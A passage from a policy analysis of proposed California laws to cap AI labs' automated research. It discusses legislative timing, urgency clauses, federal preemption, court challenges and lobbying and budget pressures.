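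Callers should ask for different things at each stage. In committee, a few members can still change the text, so their constituents should ask them to keep a particular clause. On the floor, the text is largely fixed and every member has a vote, so a short call asking for a yes vote is enough. Once both houses have passed the bill, calls should go to Becerra's office, and calls to legislators matter again only if he vetoes it.

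### When a law could take effect

Wolffe reports that Newsom thinks the laws could pass in the next few months. This would be much faster than usual. SB 813 was in committee in April 2025 and did not become law until September 2026, which was possible because a bill that stalls in the first year of a session can come back in the second. The bill also changed a lot before it passed. The March 2025 version would have given certified AI companies immunity from civil lawsuits, while the final law only lets courts consider an audit as evidence.

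The next table applies the rules on effective dates to some possible timetables. The passage dates are illustrations.

| Route | Votes needed | Possible passage | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | Majority | September 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary bill that stalls for a year, like SB 813 | Majority | September 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Urgency bill on the usual timetable | Two thirds | September 2027 | September 2027 |
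| Urgency bill rushed through the regular session | Two thirds | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Special session that ends on 28 February | Majority | February 2027 | 30 May 2027 |
| Special session with an urgency bill | Two thirds | February 2027 | February 2027 |

Only a special session or a rushed urgency bill could produce a law by May 2027 or soon after. An ordinary bill would take longer, even if 23,552 people called and every legislator agreed. Some of a law's duties may also start later than the law itself. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* lists compliance dates from January 2026 through 2028 for AI laws California had already enacted. For example, a cap that took effect in March would do little in April if companies didn't have to report their computing power until the following year.

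An urgency clause would be worth having even if the bill followed the usual timetable. In the earlier example with a speed-up of 1.7 today, a ban on automated research from 1 January 2028 would delay TED AI by 17 days, but the same ban from 1 October 2027 would delay it by about nine months. If the example is roughly right, getting the words "to take effect immediately" into the bill matters more than most other things callers could ask for.

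Getting a two-thirds vote would be difficult but possible. Democrats held 60 of the 80 Assembly seats and 30 of the 40 Senate seats after the 2024 elections. With those numbers, a bill could lose six Democrats in the Assembly and three in the Senate and still pass without Republican votes. Some Republicans might also vote for it, as some did for SB 813 in its final vote, although supporting a voluntary audit scheme was a much smaller commitment.

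Becker's bill also carries a legal risk, because an urgency statute cannot change the duties of an office. Opponents could argue that the bill does this by having the Office of Emergency Services set limits for AI companies. Drafters could reduce the risk by writing the first cap and waiting period into the statute and letting the attorney general enforce them in court, which is already his job. The quarterly adjustments could follow in an ordinary bill, though in the example above they would be badly needed within a year.

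### Federal preemption

Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could end all of this at once. The House voted for it in 2025 by passing the ten-year moratorium on state regulation. Supporters had put the moratorium in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In the Congressional Record (2025), a senator threatens to challenge this, arguing that a ban on state regulation has no effect on the federal budget. The Senate eventually removed the moratorium.

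Its supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) announced a letter from 36 attorneys general opposing the idea. In his own letter, Bonta argued that a federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling". Congress left the provision out of the bill.

President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 to limit state regulation of AI. A president can't cancel a state's law on his own, although MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes the order as having preempted state AI legislation. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened some states with the loss of broadband money. The usual legal ground for such a lawsuit is that the state law conflicts with a federal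 one. The administration has made that harder to argue by opposing federal rules on frontier AI, which leaves little federal law for California to conflict with.

Congress could still pass the missing law. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the move to strip out the 2025 moratorium, has since drafted a national AI bill of nearly 300 pages that would preempt state laws. Senator Chris Murphy has backed a bill to reverse Trump's order. Neither bill seems likely to become law soon. Voters gave Democrats control of Congress in November (Walters, 2026, *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*). The new Congress is unlikely to pass a preemption bill, and Trump would veto Murphy's. The risk of preemption to California is greatest in the last weeks of the old Congress, before any of the December bills can pass.

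A strong federal law might serve the callers better than a state one. Representative Ro Khanna has proposed a Human Control Over AI Act, which is easily confused with Becker's bill. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Khanna's act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or use it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Bonta says he is "not holding my breath" for Congress to pass anything like Becker's bill, and his doubt seems justified.

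### Challenges in court

Companies could sue without help from Washington. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision on pork helps California, but it concerned goods sold in the state. A cap on what Google's researchers in London do with chips in Nevada has no link to a sale in California, and Google would argue that the state was trying to regulate activity outside its borders. A cap tied to sales in California would be safer in court, but it would not cover labs that sell nothing.

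The monthly reports raise a free speech question. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. Chip counts are much less a matter of opinion, so a court would probably treat them more like a nutrition label. Requiring companies to report the split between safety and capabilities is legally riskier, because they disagree about what counts as safety.

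McNerney's continuous oversight might conflict with the rule against unreasonable searches. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made hotels show police their guest registers without first letting them contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. The state could argue that frontier AI is as dangerous as the few industries in which courts allow surprise inspections. It would be easier to let companies challenge a demand before a judge, with a deadline of a few days to keep them from using objections to stall.

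None of these challenges looks fatal, and careful drafting would help with all of them. Timing is the more serious problem, because a judge can suspend a law while the case goes on, which may take a year or more. For most laws that is only an inconvenience, since the rules eventually take effect. But a cap meant to gain nine months would achieve very little if a court suspended it for twelve.

### Lobbying and the state budget

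Companies could make Becker's bill ineffective without defeating it by asking for a higher percentage, a shorter wait or a formal finding before either applied. Each would sound like a reasonable technical amendment. Something similar happened to SB 53, which tech industry lobbying weakened, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored that bill too, so they know what to expect. Lawmakers have also invited AI companies to help write the new rules, according to Leathley. This is sensible, because few other people know how frontier labs use their chips, but it gives the companies an early chance to choose the definitions.

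Public opinion now favours regulating AI more than it did in 2025. Walters cites an NBC poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Democrats also spent over $100 million on advertisements accusing Republicans of being too accommodating to AI companies, so California's Democrats would find it awkward to look accommodating a few months later. But many of those voters were worried about jobs, electricity and water, and a legislator could satisfy them by restricting data centres without mentioning RSI.

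Walters points out that the same politicians rely on tax revenue from AI. California taxes investment gains as ordinary income, at rates of up to 13.3%, so the state collects a lot when employees of an AI company sell their shares. If a cap made those shares less valuable, schools and health care would get less money.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that Californians have $30 billion of taxable income from AI shares in a year, which brings in about $3.9 billion at 13%. If the cap cut that income by a fifth, the state would lose about $800 million, or less than half a percent of a general fund of more than $200 billion. A crash across the whole stock market would cost the state far more, but a limit on RSI at five labs probably wouldn't cause one by itself, since the labs could keep selling the models they already have.

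Legislators may be more nervous than these numbers justify, partly because of the calendar. The governor revises the budget in mid-May and the Legislature has to pass it by 15 June, so the first house would be voting on the AI bills just as members learned how much money the state had. If revenue is short that month, they will listen carefully to an AI company that mentions its employees' taxes, and the drive is scheduled to have stopped calling by then.
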